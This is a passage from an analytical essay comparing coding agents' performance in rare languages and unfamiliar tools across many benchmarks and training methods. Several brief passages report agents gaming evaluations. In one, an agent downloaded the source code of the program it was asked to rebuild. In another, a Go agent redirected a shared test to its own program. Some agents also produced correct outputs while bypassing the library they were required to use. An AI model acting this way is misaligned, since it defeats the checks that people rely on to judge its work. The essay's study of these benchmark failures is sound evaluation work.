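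Sharma and colleagues also varied the language of the generator. With JavaScript, Opus 4.6 solved 63 Brainfuck problems and GPT-5.4 solved 77, almost the same as with Python. With Rust, the models solved 55 and 79. The method doesn't depend on Python, but models know all three languages well. The researchers didn't test a generator written in a rare language such as Racket, so it's unclear whether the method depends on a familiar one.

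### Passing the method to weaker agents

If strong agents succeed because they have a good idea, telling weaker agents the idea should help them. Sharma and colleagues summarized Opus 4.6's approach as advice to use a generator, build reusable parts, test locally, and regenerate faulty code instead of patching it by hand. They gave three weaker agents this advice alone in one condition, and in another they added a small library of working helper code, taken mostly from Opus 4.6's sessions. The library had code for assigning cells, doing arithmetic on decimal digits, printing numbers, and simulating Befunge-98, but no solutions to the benchmark problems.

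The table shows how many of the 80 problems each agent solved.

| Agent and language | No help | Written advice | Advice and library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5, Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Haiku 4.5, Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

With the library, Sonnet 4.6 matched Opus 4.6's unaided score in Brainfuck and beat it in Befunge-98. Written advice on strategy alone made almost no difference, so Sharma and colleagues conclude that Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini mainly had trouble building the machinery.

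However, the library supplied a large part of the solutions. In a task such as adding two integers in Brainfuck, most of the difficulty is in handling decimal digits, and the library already contained code for that. It makes sense that this helped more than general advice, but Haiku 4.5 surprisingly solved almost nothing with the same code.

For a company, the more encouraging result is that one agent's discoveries can help another. A strong agent could spend a session building and testing helper code for an unfamiliar tool, and cheaper agents could then use it. An agent as weak as Haiku 4.5 may not benefit, so the company should check whether its cheaper agent does.

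Another experiment limited the agents to 3, 5, 15 or 30 local runs per problem, or set no limit. Opus 4.6 solved more problems in both Brainfuck and Befunge-98 as the limit rose. Sonnet 4.6 improved in Befunge-98 but not Brainfuck, and Haiku 4.5 stayed near zero at every limit. More runs probably didn't help in those cases because the agents couldn't tell from a wrong output what to change.

The best agents needed few attempts at most problems. When Opus 4.6 had up to 30 runs per Brainfuck problem, the problems it solved most commonly took three or fewer, though a few took 12 or more. On the first 20 problems, it solved at least as many as Sonnet 4.6 with fewer tokens. In Befunge-98, it solved all 20 with about half as many tokens as Sonnet. Once Opus 4.6 had a working set of functions, each new problem took less effort.

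### What the familiar language contributes

Supporters of both the in-session view and the exposure view can cite these results. An exposure theorist can say that the agents never became good at Brainfuck. They did the difficult work in Python, JavaScript or Rust, which they knew from training, and used Brainfuck only as an output format. Without a familiar language, they failed almost two-thirds of the problems.

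The agents may also have got the idea of a generator from training. Some public Brainfuck repositories probably contain compilers, programs that translate another language into Brainfuck, and an agent that had seen one would have an example to follow. Sharma and colleagues don't claim that the agents had never seen such programs.

Supporters of this view can reply that all six agents are proficient in Python, and that Sonnet 4.6 fixes Python bugs nearly as well as Opus 4.6. Yet Sonnet solved 12 Brainfuck problems and Opus solved 64. Familiarity with Python may be necessary, but it doesn't explain this difference. Opus also worked out for itself that it should use Python, then debugged a code generator until its output ran correctly in an unfamiliar language. Human programmers rely on familiar tools in the same way when they learn something new.

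I think the view that strong agents work out unfamiliar interfaces during the task is right about esoteric languages, but it applies only partly to a company's software. Brainfuck is awkward to write, but it has few rules, and an agent can avoid most of the awkwardness by writing a program that generates the code. Calling a function in a private payments library usually takes one line of ordinary Python, but the programmer may not know what happens when a customer pays in two currencies or a refund arrives before the payment has cleared. A code generator can't supply that information, so the agent has to find it in documents or source code, or by experiment.

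Generated code can be unwelcome even when it works. An unreadable 24,500-byte Brainfuck program passes a hidden test, but the people who maintain a company's configuration files may not accept files they can't read. If an agent generates those files from Python, the company also has to maintain the Python program. The method is therefore better suited to formats that programs already produce than to files people expect to read and edit by hand.

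### Rebuilding a program from its behaviour

Some benchmarks test directly whether an agent can discover how software behaves. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a compiled program and its user documentation, and asked them to write source code that behaves identically. The agents could run the program but not read or decompile it, and they had no internet access. The 200 programs range from small command-line tools to the SQLite database and the PHP interpreter.

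The documentation lists the program's options, but the agent has to find many details by trying inputs. For example, one hidden test for the compression tool zstd compresses random data, changes one byte of the result, and checks that the tool's test option reports an error. An agent can discover this behaviour by experiment only if it thinks of damaging a file on purpose.

Yang and colleagues tested nine models with a simple harness and examined in detail how four of them worked. These four used 22.6% to 34.1% of their actions to run or inspect the original program. The Claude models kept returning to it while they wrote, whereas GPT-5.4 took nearly all its actions within the first 30 turns.

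No agent reproduced any program perfectly. That standard is strict, because a typical program has 770 tests and an agent must pass them all. But even the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests for only 3% of the programs. The agents had everything they needed to do better, since they could always run the original program and compare its output with their own.

The agents had six hours and up to 1,000 steps per program, but in 98.1% of the runs they submitted their work before reaching either limit. GPT-5.4 used a median of 17 commands per program and wrote nearly all of its code in one edit. The same model solved almost every problem in the esoteric languages, though with its highest reasoning setting and a different harness. The contrast suggests that an agent able to work out an unfamiliar interface doesn't always make the effort, especially when it gets no feedback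 that its work is incomplete.

Models that experimented more did not always get better results. Gemini 3.1 Pro spent the largest share of its actions on the original program but did not reach the 95% mark on any of the 200 tasks. Sonnet 4.6 used more than five times as many commands as Opus 4.7 but reached that mark about half as often.

However, a larger budget may help a strong agent. In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark Epoch AI developed with the evaluation group METR, models also rebuild whole programs without seeing the source code. Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines, and passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. The run took 14 hours and cost $251. Epoch AI thinks the same work would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. In ProgramBench, the same model's runs cost an average of $3.81 per program. The two benchmarks use different programs, so the comparison can't show how much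 of the difference in results is due to money and time.

### Whether the agents recognised the programs

Both benchmarks use public software, so an agent that appears to work out a program's behaviour may partly be remembering its code. *MirrorCode* includes three private targets, but Epoch AI doesn't say that their code is private too. *Thoughts on ProgramBench Part 1* (2026) reports a clear sign of recall. In one of four attempts to rebuild cmatrix, which fills the terminal with falling characters, a DeepSeek model put the original authors' names at the top of its code.

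The first defence against this objection is that a model may recognise a program without being able to reproduce it. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, which introduces a revised set of 50 tasks, compares this to the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that A is B cannot answer when asked about B. Likewise, a model might have read a program's code but be unable to reconstruct it from the program's behaviour.

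The comparison is weak because the agent often doesn't need to infer everything from the program's behaviour. Many programs print their own name in their help text. In early trials with internet access, Yang and colleagues saw Claude Opus 4.5 identify programs, typically from this text, and download their source code. Even without internet access, a model that knows a program's name could try to recall its code.

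Yang and colleagues also forced the agents to use a different programming language from the original. Scores fell for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, as they would if those models had been relying on remembered code. But all three GPT models improved by 4.2%, and the others hardly changed. The rule raised the share of runs using Python from 36% to 51%, so some agents may have improved because they were working in a language that suited them better. A model could also translate remembered code, so an unchanged score doesn't rule out recall.

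Epoch AI's evidence is better because it screened its programs for signs that models had memorised them. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation did not dominate the results, but it can't rule out some contribution. That seems fair, and the agents in these tests probably worked out a good deal of what they reproduced, though the exact amount is unknown.

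### Games without instructions

Agents are much less likely to succeed through recall when a game is new. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to discover what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The score depends on completing levels and on how few actions the player takes.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on games that are not fully public. In a run at its maximum reasoning setting, the model used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a score of 7.8% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

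ARC Prize also let Astra play in a harness where it could write and run code, and it behaved much like the agents that wrote Brainfuck generators. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, then others to handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. Another program compared the predictions with what happened in the game. Astra was modeling an unfamiliar system in a familiar language and correcting the model by experiment. The game had no manual, so this is closer to working out an undocumented tool than anything in the Brainfuck study.

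The 99.9% score depends heavily on what the model could keep from earlier in the game. Astra achieved it in a harness that preserves its hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long sessions. In ARC Prize's standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write, its best score was 62.7%. At the low reasoning setting, it scored 98.0% in the first harness and 17.5% in the standard one. Coding agents also risk losing earlier information whenever a harness summarises a long session. To address this, OpenAI has an experimental Codex feature that lets Astra keep notes and search earlier parts of a session.

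OpenAI also reports progress on real software. In SRE-Bench, a model has to work out the core logic of a compiled program without its source code. Astra, unlike the agents in ProgramBench, could analyse the compiled file itself. It solved 88.0% of the tasks on the first attempt, compared with 55.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The results from spring 2026 therefore probably understate what the best current agents can discover about an unfamiliar program.

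Agents that learn an interface by experimenting still need a system that is safe to experiment on. ARC Prize notes that its games are deterministic, with fixed rules and goals, so the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. A player can also make a bad move without harming anyone. An agent can't safely learn how a live payments system handles refunds by issuing them to real customers. It needs a test copy that behaves like the real system, and a company may not have one for old or heavily customised software.

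## The view that the gap depends on what developers train for

Model developers can add to the code that programmers publish by having a model generate more, or they can let a model practise in a rare language and reward it when its programs pass tests. On the training-effort view, doing this for languages such as COBOL and Racket should make coding agents much better at them. So far, developers have mostly put their effort elsewhere.

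Python has far more users than these languages, and popular tests also favour it. LiveCodeBench, a widely used collection of competition problems, covers only Python. *Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, 2026) extended it to other languages, and models that were strong in Python often did much worse in those. A developer who chose training methods by their LiveCodeBench scores would not have noticed this drop. The software engineer Dan Luu has also said that laboratories put less training effort into obscure languages.

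The exposure view attributes the same low scores to the scarcity of public code. The two views imply different results when someone trains a model on a language that still has little public code. Researchers have done this in two main ways.

### Translating tested Python functions

The first method, MultiPL-T, dates from 2023 and is how Cassano and colleagues produced their translated training examples in Racket, OCaml and other languages. It starts with a documented Python function such as this one:

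```python
def every_other(items):
    """Return every second item, starting with the first."""
    return items[::2]
```

A model writes tests for the function, such as one that checks that `every_other([5, 6, 7])` equals `[5, 7]`. The researchers run the tests on the original function and discard any that it fails. They also discard functions whose tests cover too little of the code.

Next, the model translates the function into the rare language, here Lua. It makes many attempts because most may be wrong. An ordinary conversion program, not the model, translates the tests. The tests contain only simple values, so the program only has to make changes like rewriting `[5, 6, 7]` as `{5, 6, 7}`.

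The last step is to run the translated tests. Suppose the model's Lua version contains this loop:

```lua
for i = 0, #items, 2 do table.insert(result, items[i]) end
```

This loop looks up positions 0 and 2, but lists in Lua start at position 1, so it returns `{6}`. The correct output is `{5, 7}`, so the translation fails the test and the researchers discard it. A version whose loop starts at 1 passes and becomes a training example.

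The method works even if the translating model is bad at the language. If each attempt at a function has an independent 7% chance of being right, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.93^50, or about 97%. The tests then pick out the correct ones. But a model that never translates some kind of function correctly will produce no examples of it, so the collection is biased towards code the model could already sometimes write.

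Cassano and colleagues used this method to train several models. The table gives approximate pass@1 scores for one of them, the 15-billion-parameter StarCoderBase, on the HumanEval functions translated into each language.

| Language | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Julia | 21% | 35% |
| Lua | 27% | 31% |
| Racket | 12% | 21% |
| OCaml | 7% | 20% |
| R | 10% | 17% |

The same model scored about 30% in Python, so after the extra training it did at least as well in Julia and Lua as in Python. It still scored well below its Python result in the other three languages. R had the lowest score, although it has more public repositories than any of the other four.

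These scores are very low by current standards, but the comparison is unusually well controlled because it involves the same model before and after training, and the amount of public Racket or OCaml code did not change in between. Cassano and colleagues also report that training on the translated functions helped more than training for longer. These results are hard to reconcile with a strict version of the exposure view, in which only the amount of naturally occurring code matters. They easily fit a looser version, since the models still learned from tens of thousands of examples in the rare language.

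Part of the gain could have come from the form of the training examples. Each one is a short function with a description, like the test problems, so the models practised the type of task as well as the language. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the trained models also beat other fine-tuned versions of the same base models (versions trained further on selected examples).

A bigger limitation is that a model can learn from the translations only what the Python functions do. A translated function is correct Racket, but it may be written in a Python style. The model is also unlikely to learn about macros, which Racket programmers use to extend their language, or about packages that have no Python counterpart.

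Generating data matters because there is often too little real code for further training. In *Enhancing Code Generation for Low-Resource Languages*, Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2025) tested six models on R and Racket and found that fine-tuning usually worked best for small models but could make very large ones worse at the rare language. They suspect there was too little data to update so many parameters well.

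A small community can still get useful results. *Teaching LLMs a Low-Resource Language* describes models trained for Pharo, a Smalltalk-inspired language whose editor could previously suggest only one token at a time. It reports that these models complete Pharo code better than general-purpose ones. However, completing a line of code is a much smaller task than those people give coding agents.

### Practising against tests

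The second method uses reinforcement learning and needs no example programs in the rare language. The model attempts a problem many times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Developers already train models this way in Python, but doing it in another language used to require a new set of problems, tests written in that language and software to run them.

In 2025, researchers removed most of this work by judging programs only by their input and output. They first had a model rewrite existing Python problems in this form. A Python test might require that `count_vowels("banana")` return 3. In the rewritten problem, the program reads `banana` and must print `3`, so the same problem can be used for Fortran, OCaml or any other language that can read and print text.

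A short configuration file then specifies how to run programs in the chosen language. For Fortran, it needs little more than the commands to compile a file and run the resulting program. The system runs each attempt on the test inputs, compares the printed output with the expected output, and gives a reward of 1 if everything matches and 0 otherwise.

A common way to turn these rewards into training is to compare several attempts at the same problem:

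advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group

If 2 of 8 attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each passing attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the tokens in the passing programs and less likely to produce those in the failing ones.

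If all 8 attempts fail, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore depends on how much the model knows at the start. If each attempt has a 5% chance of passing, a group of 16 contains at least one success 56% of the time, but with a 0.1% chance that falls to less than 2%. A model that almost never writes a working program in a language therefore needs other help first, such as a syntax guide in the prompt, translated examples or easier problems.

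The researchers applied the method to Lua, Julia, R, OCaml and Fortran. A model with 4 billion parameters came to perform about as well as other open models with 16 to 70 billion. The method also worked with larger models and models from other families. Because the problems came from Python datasets, this is further evidence that a model can improve in a rare language without much new human-written code in that language.

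Tests of this kind don't measure how a program gets its answer. A model can earn the full reward with Fortran code that programmers wouldn't want to maintain. The problem is worse for a library, because a model may write a program that produces the right output without calling the library, as some models did in Zhang and colleagues' experiment with ndonnx. Developers would have to choose training tasks that can't reasonably be done without the library, or check that the program uses it.

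### Building a database in 20 languages

Both methods were developed mostly with small models that wrote short programs. In October 2026, OpenAI published results for much larger tasks in *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages*, which covers COBOL, Fortran, OCaml, Visual Basic and other languages. OpenAI says it acted on feedback from developers and business customers that coding models often struggled with such languages. The problem matters to many of these customers because COBOL is involved in 95% of ATM transactions, and Fortran programs are used for weather forecasts and for the safety analysis of nuclear reactors.

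In OpenAI's MultiLangBench test, a model has to write a SQLite-compatible database engine from scratch in each of 20 programming languages. SQLite is a small database that stores its data in a single file and answers SQL queries. A compatible engine has to parse the queries, store and find records, and return the same results as SQLite. This is a far larger job than writing any of the functions in HumanEval.

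The table compares GPT-5.6 Sol with its successor GPT-6 Astra, using the pass rates in Hipertextual's *ChatGPT ya programa en COBOL* (2026).

| Language | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| COBOL | 10.9% | 72.1% | 61.2 |
| Fortran | 21.4% | 83.5% | 62.1 |
| Average of all 20 | 26.8% | 87.4% | 60.6 |

Astra also scored nearly 90% in Visual Basic. The rise in the COBOL score from 10.9% to 72.1% must have come from something OpenAI did in the training or the model's design, because the amount of public COBOL code can't have grown enough between two model releases to explain it.

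The choice of SQLite narrows what the test measures. SQLite's source code is public, its file format and SQL dialect are thoroughly documented, and programmers have written about its design for decades, so a model probably knows a great deal about how the finished engine should work before it starts. MultiLangBench therefore changes the language but keeps a famous task, much as CangjieBench did on a smaller scale with Python exercises. This helps isolate the effect of the language, but it is weaker evidence about how agents would handle a COBOL payroll system whose rules nobody has written down.

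Some of the languages also suit the job better than others. COBOL was designed for business records with fixed-length fields. A database engine has to handle text of any length and nested SQL expressions. Programmers usually parse nested expressions with recursive functions, which traditional COBOL doesn't support. An experienced COBOL programmer would find this project awkward too, so training may not explain all of the gap between COBOL's 72.1% and the average.

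### Better at rare languages or better at everything

According to Hipertextual, OpenAI trained its models to write and migrate code in these languages. If that training caused the improvement, Astra should have improved more in the rare languages than in the common ones. If it improved as much in Python as in COBOL, a general gain in programming ability is the more natural explanation.

The available figures look more like a general gain. COBOL and Fortran each rose by almost the same number of percentage points as the 20-language average. Percentage points can mislead when some scores approach 100%, but the odds of passing (the pass rate divided by the failure rate) also rose by similar factors, about 21-fold in COBOL and 19-fold for both Fortran and the average.

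COBOL's gap hardly changed, from 15.9 points below the average with GPT-5.6 Sol to 15.3 points below with Astra. Fortran's gap narrowed slightly, from 5.4 points to 3.9. All the scores rose together, whereas on the strongest reading of the training-effort view, directed effort should have closed these gaps.

This doesn't refute the view, because the average is a poor substitute for Python. If OpenAI trained on all 20 languages with similar effort, one would expect similar gains. Comparing two versions of the same model, only one of which had the extra training in rare languages, would separate the explanations. Another useful test would be to leave one rare language out of the training and check whether the model improved at it anyway. MultiPL-T's before-and-after scores are less impressive than Astra's but better evidence of what caused the change.

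Astra did improve in many areas unrelated to COBOL. OpenAI presents it as a general model with advances in computer use, science, cybersecurity and professional work, and it did far better than its predecessor on the ARC-AGI-3 games. An agent that can work out an unknown game by experiment will probably also be better at finding out why a COBOL program won't compile.

The newer model, Astra, also did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol in common languages on an outside test. Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026) measures how well models rewrite a working program in another language, and its largest part uses 30 open-source programs in Python, Java, Kotlin, Rust and C++. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 47.2% of the hidden tests on average, and Astra passed 67.5%. When the program had to be rewritten in Python, the scores were 47.9% and 65.3%. These results don't show how much of Astra's gain in COBOL came from COBOL-specific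 training, because a gain on one benchmark can't be subtracted from a gain on another.

Better evidence that training choices matter is that different models did best in different languages. Factory's *Legacy Bench* (2026) tests agents on COBOL, Fortran, BASIC, assembly language, and old versions of Java and C. In April 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex had the best overall score, 42.5%, running in Factory's own harness. It also led in COBOL, with 34.8%, but did poorly in C, one of the most common languages. Factory reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro had a lower overall score, 38.7%, but the best result in BASIC, 81.0%.

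Developers' different choices about training data and practice tasks would explain the uneven results more easily than a single general skill or the amount of public code in each language. If one general skill determined the scores, the same model should have led in most languages. Models trained on much the same internet should also have had similar strengths, including C, if public code were the main factor. The evidence is indirect, because developers don't publish their training choices in enough detail to check. Factory also has an interest in the results it published, because it sells the harness that ranked first.

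OpenAI's stated aim makes the distinction less sharp. TecStudio's *OpenAI lança GPT-6 Astra para programar em COBOL e Fortran* (2026) quotes the company as wanting models to apply software engineering skills in more languages, including understanding unfamiliar repositories, using build tools, running tests and debugging failures. The in-session view relies on most of these skills. Training a model to use them in Fortran could make it better at Fortran, at coping with unfamiliar tools in general, or both.

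### Moving programs out of COBOL

Many organisations would rather replace their COBOL than have an agent write more of it. OpenAI's second test therefore requires a model to rewrite an existing COBOL application in C++, Java, Kotlin, Python or Rust so that it behaves identically. Hidden tests compare the output byte for byte, and a migration counts as successful only if it passes every test.

This standard is demanding because COBOL behaves in ways that other languages don't. A field declared with five digits prints 42 as `00042`. If a program moves 1250 into a three-digit field, COBOL keeps only `250` and the program continues running. A Java programmer would normally regard this truncation as a bug, but another system may have depended on it for 30 years.

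GPT-6.1 Sol completed 86.6% of the migrations at low reasoning effort and 97.9% at a higher setting. TecStudio reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 5.4%. That figure calls for some caution because TecStudio and Hipertextual disagree about which of the newer models took the test.

A rule that every test must pass can turn a small change in accuracy into a large change in the score. If each application had 100 independent tests, a model that passed each one 97.1% of the time would complete about 5% of the migrations, because 0.971^100 is roughly 0.05. To complete 97.9%, it would have to pass each test 99.98% of the time. Real tests aren't independent, so this example is only an illustration. The strict score is reasonable to report, because a bank needs the whole application to work, but a score near 5% doesn't imply that the older model understood almost no COBOL.

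In another part of Vals AI's benchmark, models rewrite ten COBOL programs in Java. The programs include open-source software and business systems built for the test, with batch jobs, unusual file formats and terminal screens. The models work offline, and a separate checker gives a zero to any submission that wraps the original program or hardcodes the expected answers. Unlike OpenAI, Vals AI gives partial credit by averaging the share of hidden tests passed.

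The overall score gives the 30 modern programs three times the weight of the ten COBOL ones, so the COBOL score equals 4 × overall − 3 × modern. For GPT-5.6 Sol, this is 4 × 52.92 − 3 × 47.2, or about 70%. GPT-6.1 Sol also scores about 70%, and Astra about 68%. The newer models therefore show no improvement in COBOL, which seems to contradict OpenAI's results.

The likely reason is a fault in the test. None of the 79 models on the leaderboard scores above about 70% on COBOL, and 14 of the top 20 are within 0.2 points of that limit. Even Mistral Large 4 Preview reaches it, though it passed only 17.4% of the tests on the modern programs. If the programs were merely hard, models would have earned partial credit and their scores would have varied more. The shared limit suggests that many models reproduced seven of the ten programs completely and that no model could get any credit for the other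 three. Vals AI has since archived this version and replaced it with one that has revised test suites and a different harness.

So the benchmark can't confirm or contradict the jump that OpenAI measured, but it does suggest that GPT-5.6 Sol could already migrate some COBOL programs without a mistake. If so, strict scoring can't be the only reason for the model's 5.4% in OpenAI's test, and OpenAI's applications were probably larger or more intricate than most of Vals AI's. Factory's results from the spring also differ from Vals AI's, since COBOL migrations to Java, Rust or C++ rarely worked there. The difficulty of a migration evidently depends a great deal on the program, so a company with COBOL to replace would learn more from testing an agent on two or three of its own applications than from any of these averages.

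Success at migration is also limited evidence of skill in COBOL, because the agent has to read the old language but writes in a common one. Factory found that agents moved Fortran code to C++ far more successfully than they wrote new Fortran, and concluded that writing the old language was the bottleneck. For an organisation that plans to keep its COBOL and have an agent maintain it, Astra's 72.1% on MultiLangBench is therefore more relevant than the 97.9%.

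### Tools that developers have no reason to train on

Little COBOL code is public, but the language has thousands of commercial users, so a developer can expect to earn back the cost of improving its model's COBOL skills. Only one company uses an internal configuration language, so models won't be trained on it unless that company shares its code with a developer or trains an open model itself.

The two training methods also fit private tools less well than rare languages. MultiPL-T needs an equivalent in a common language for each function it translates. A sorting function does the same thing in Python and Racket, but public Python code contains no equivalent of a company's rules for approving a refund. Practice against tests could work if the company can supply many realistic tasks, reliable tests and a copy of its systems on which a model can fail thousands of times. But those resources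 would also give an ordinary coding agent most of what it needs to learn the tool by experiment, without being trained on it.

Training has one advantage over learning during the task, because the model keeps what it learned after the session ends. The drawback is that it also keeps outdated information when the tool changes. A company that renames a function in its payments library can correct the documentation the same afternoon, but a model trained on the old name will keep suggesting that name until someone retrains the model.

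## Whether rare languages still cost an agent that can run its code

If an agent's skill in a language depends on how much of it the model saw in training, the agent should keep doing worse in OCaml than in Python even when it can compile its program, read the errors and try again. If strong agents learn unfamiliar tools as they work, most of that gap should disappear. If the training-effort view is right, the gap should depend on which languages the developer has trained the model for.

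Most benchmarks give agents different tasks in each language, so they can't show whether rare languages are still harder for agents that can run their code. In *LoLBench* (2026), which tests agents on long development tasks in large software systems, the best agent completed 32.0% of the Python tasks, while the best results in Java, Go, Rust and C/C++ were 11.1% to 14.3%. Java has nearly as much public code as Python, so its low score probably reflects harder tasks. In *RepoLaunch* (2026), which uses a different set of projects, Java was the easiest language and Rust was the hardest.

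Experiments that give agents the same task in several languages provide better evidence. They show that a rare language can cause three problems. The agent may fail, it may succeed but use more time and money, or it may deliver a program with errors that its own tests missed. A company would notice the first two quickly but might not discover the third until the program was in use.

### Whether the agent still succeeds

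Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026), in *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, tested five models on the same 100 LiveCodeBench problems in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml. The agent had up to 40 turns and ten minutes per problem, a working compiler, and a script that ran all the tests and showed which ones failed. The table gives the share of problems for which the agent at some point had a program that passed every test.

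| Model | Python | Java | Rust | OCaml |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| GLM-5.2 | 100% | 97% | 97% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 96% | 96% | 95% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 84% | 79% | 84% | 77% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 84% | 82% | 86% | 62% |

GPT-5.5 solved three fewer problems in OCaml than in Python, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved three more, but these differences are too small to mean much. Gemma, a small open model, solved 22 fewer in OCaml.

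Gemma struggled mostly with OCaml's syntax and types, not with the algorithms, and 92% of its failed OCaml drafts didn't compile. On one problem it made no progress 14 times, often resubmitting earlier drafts, before it identified the error. The unchanged algorithm then compiled and passed all the tests. The compiler had reported errors throughout, but an agent also has to work out what the messages mean.

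These conditions were favourable because the problems were short, the tests were visible, and OCaml is uncommon but not obscure. In *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026), Acher and Jézéquel describe a much larger task in much rarer languages. Between February and April 2026, Claude Code and Codex built 34 chess engines in 17 languages, including COBOL, Brainfuck and TeX, a typesetting language. An engine has to generate legal moves, search ahead, evaluate positions and exchange moves with other chess programs, which typically takes 500 to 5,000 lines of code. Acher opened most sessions with a short, general request. He then installed missing software, reported errors and asked for stronger play, but didn't suggest algorithms.

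The agents produced at least one working engine in every language. Acher and Jézéquel found no earlier public engine of similar scope in TeX, APL, Icon or Brainfuck, so the agents probably didn't copy one, although they could draw on the many chess programs in common languages. The agents didn't always keep to the assigned language. Early drafts of an engine in CSS, which normally styles web pages, used a Python chess library to find the legal moves, and the Codex engine in Brainfuck kept part of its logic in Python. Even so, by the spring of 2026, agents supervised by a person could build a complete program in almost any language.

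In August 2026, a software engineer published two experiments that also used large tasks but left the agents to work alone. Both used GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, at medium effort and at the highest setting, "ultra". In the first, the agent wrote decoders for the zstd compression format in a wide range of languages. It had the official specification but no internet access or tests. In the second, it rebuilt Pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats, using materials and visible tests from ProgramBench. A separate set of hidden tests determined the score.

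Obscure languages tended to do worse in both the zstd and Pandoc experiments. On zstd, programs in more popular languages tended to be more correct and cheaper to produce, though the correlation was weak to moderate. This is evidence that rarity still affects how well a strong agent with a compiler does, but popularity isn't the only difference between the languages. Assembly did badly, especially on Pandoc, and a human programmer would also struggle to write a document converter in it.

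In a third experiment, agents scored about zero in every programming language. They had to implement a board game from printed rules that are ambiguous and sometimes differ from their intended meaning, along with an unofficial list of corrections and comments from players. Many business rules are just as poorly written, so their requirements may be a bigger obstacle than the programming language.

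Comparisons between languages are easy to get wrong. The engineer had coding agents set up the zstd and Pandoc experiments and then fix over 100 faults in them, with each fault counted once for every language it affected. The faults included an outdated Zig compiler and an instruction to Haskell agents not to use a common library for handling bytes, and others probably remain.

The engineer also re-examined someone else's comparison of 600 agent runs, in which the only failures were in Rust and Haskell. The Rust programs failed because one test looked for them in the wrong folder, though the comparison's author had suggested that both languages are difficult for AI. An agent working in Go then placed a link to its own program at that location, so this test checked the Go program in every later run, whatever the language. When the engineer rescored the Rust programs correctly, they passed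 every test.

Two tasks are too few to rank languages, but they suggest that rare languages still cause some failures on large jobs. Newer models fail much less often, though even GPT-6 Astra scored about 15 points lower in COBOL than its average on MultiLangBench.

### Why Elixir scored highest in one benchmark

A widely cited result from *AutoCodeBench* (Chou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict this. The benchmark tested more than 30 models on 3,920 problems in 20 languages. Elixir is far less common than Python, but it had the highest share of problems that at least one model solved, at 97.5%, compared with 63.3% for Python and 52.8% for PHP, the lowest. Claude Opus 4 alone solved 80.3% of the Elixir problems but only 40.3% of the Python ones. Dashbit's *Why Elixir is the best language for AI* builds on these figures, though Dashbit specialises in Elixir and so has an interest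 in the matter.

However, each language had its own set of coding problems. For Python and five other languages, a model turned pieces of public code into problems with tests. The other 14 had too little varied code, so Chou and colleagues translated leftover problems from a better-supplied language, such as Python for Elixir.

They then tried to remove the easy problems. A fairly weak model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, attempted each problem ten times, and they discarded it only if all ten attempts passed. This removed about a quarter of the Python problems.

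A small drop in the weak model's reliability can greatly reduce how often such a filter removes easy problems. If the model has a 99% chance of solving an easy problem in Python on each attempt, it will pass ten times in a row about 90% of the time (0.99^10), so the filter will usually remove the problem. If occasional syntax errors lower that chance to 90% in Elixir, the filter will remove the same problem only about 35% of the time (0.9^10). Chou and colleagues also think the filter probably left easy problems in the less common languages.

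That may not be the whole explanation. The Julia problems were also translations and went through the same filter, yet Claude Opus 4 scored 55.5% on them, close to its overall average of 52.4%. Either the filter worked better in Julia, or something else about Elixir or its problems helped the models.

Opus 4's Elixir score is 28 points above its average on the full benchmark, but only 1 point above on a smaller version that leaves out the problems most models solved. This drop could mean that the full benchmark has too many easy Elixir problems. It would also happen if models were truly better at Elixir, because those problems are left out whatever the reason models solved them.

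The main scores in *AutoCodeBench* also come from single answers, not from agents. A fair test would give an agent the same problems in both languages and let it use the compiler. Without such a test, the benchmark is a poor reason to choose Elixir, and it doesn't show that agents do as well in rare languages as in common ones.

### Extra money and time

An agent that succeeds in a rare language may still take longer to get there. Wu and colleagues measured this in output tokens, the text that the model writes, including its reasoning. Because some problems need far more work than others, they compared the languages on the same problems with a statistical model:

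log(output tokens) = language effect + problem effect + random variation

Python's language effect is zero by definition. If another language has an effect of 0.26, the model writes about 1.30 (e^0.26) times as many tokens in that language as in Python on the same problem. The table gives these multiples.

| Model | Java | Rust | OCaml |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.30 | 1.36 | 1.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.18 | 1.16 | 1.28 |
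| GLM-5.2 | 1.34 | 1.57 | 1.54 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 1.21 | 1.20 | 1.69 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.85 | 1.07 | 1.44 |

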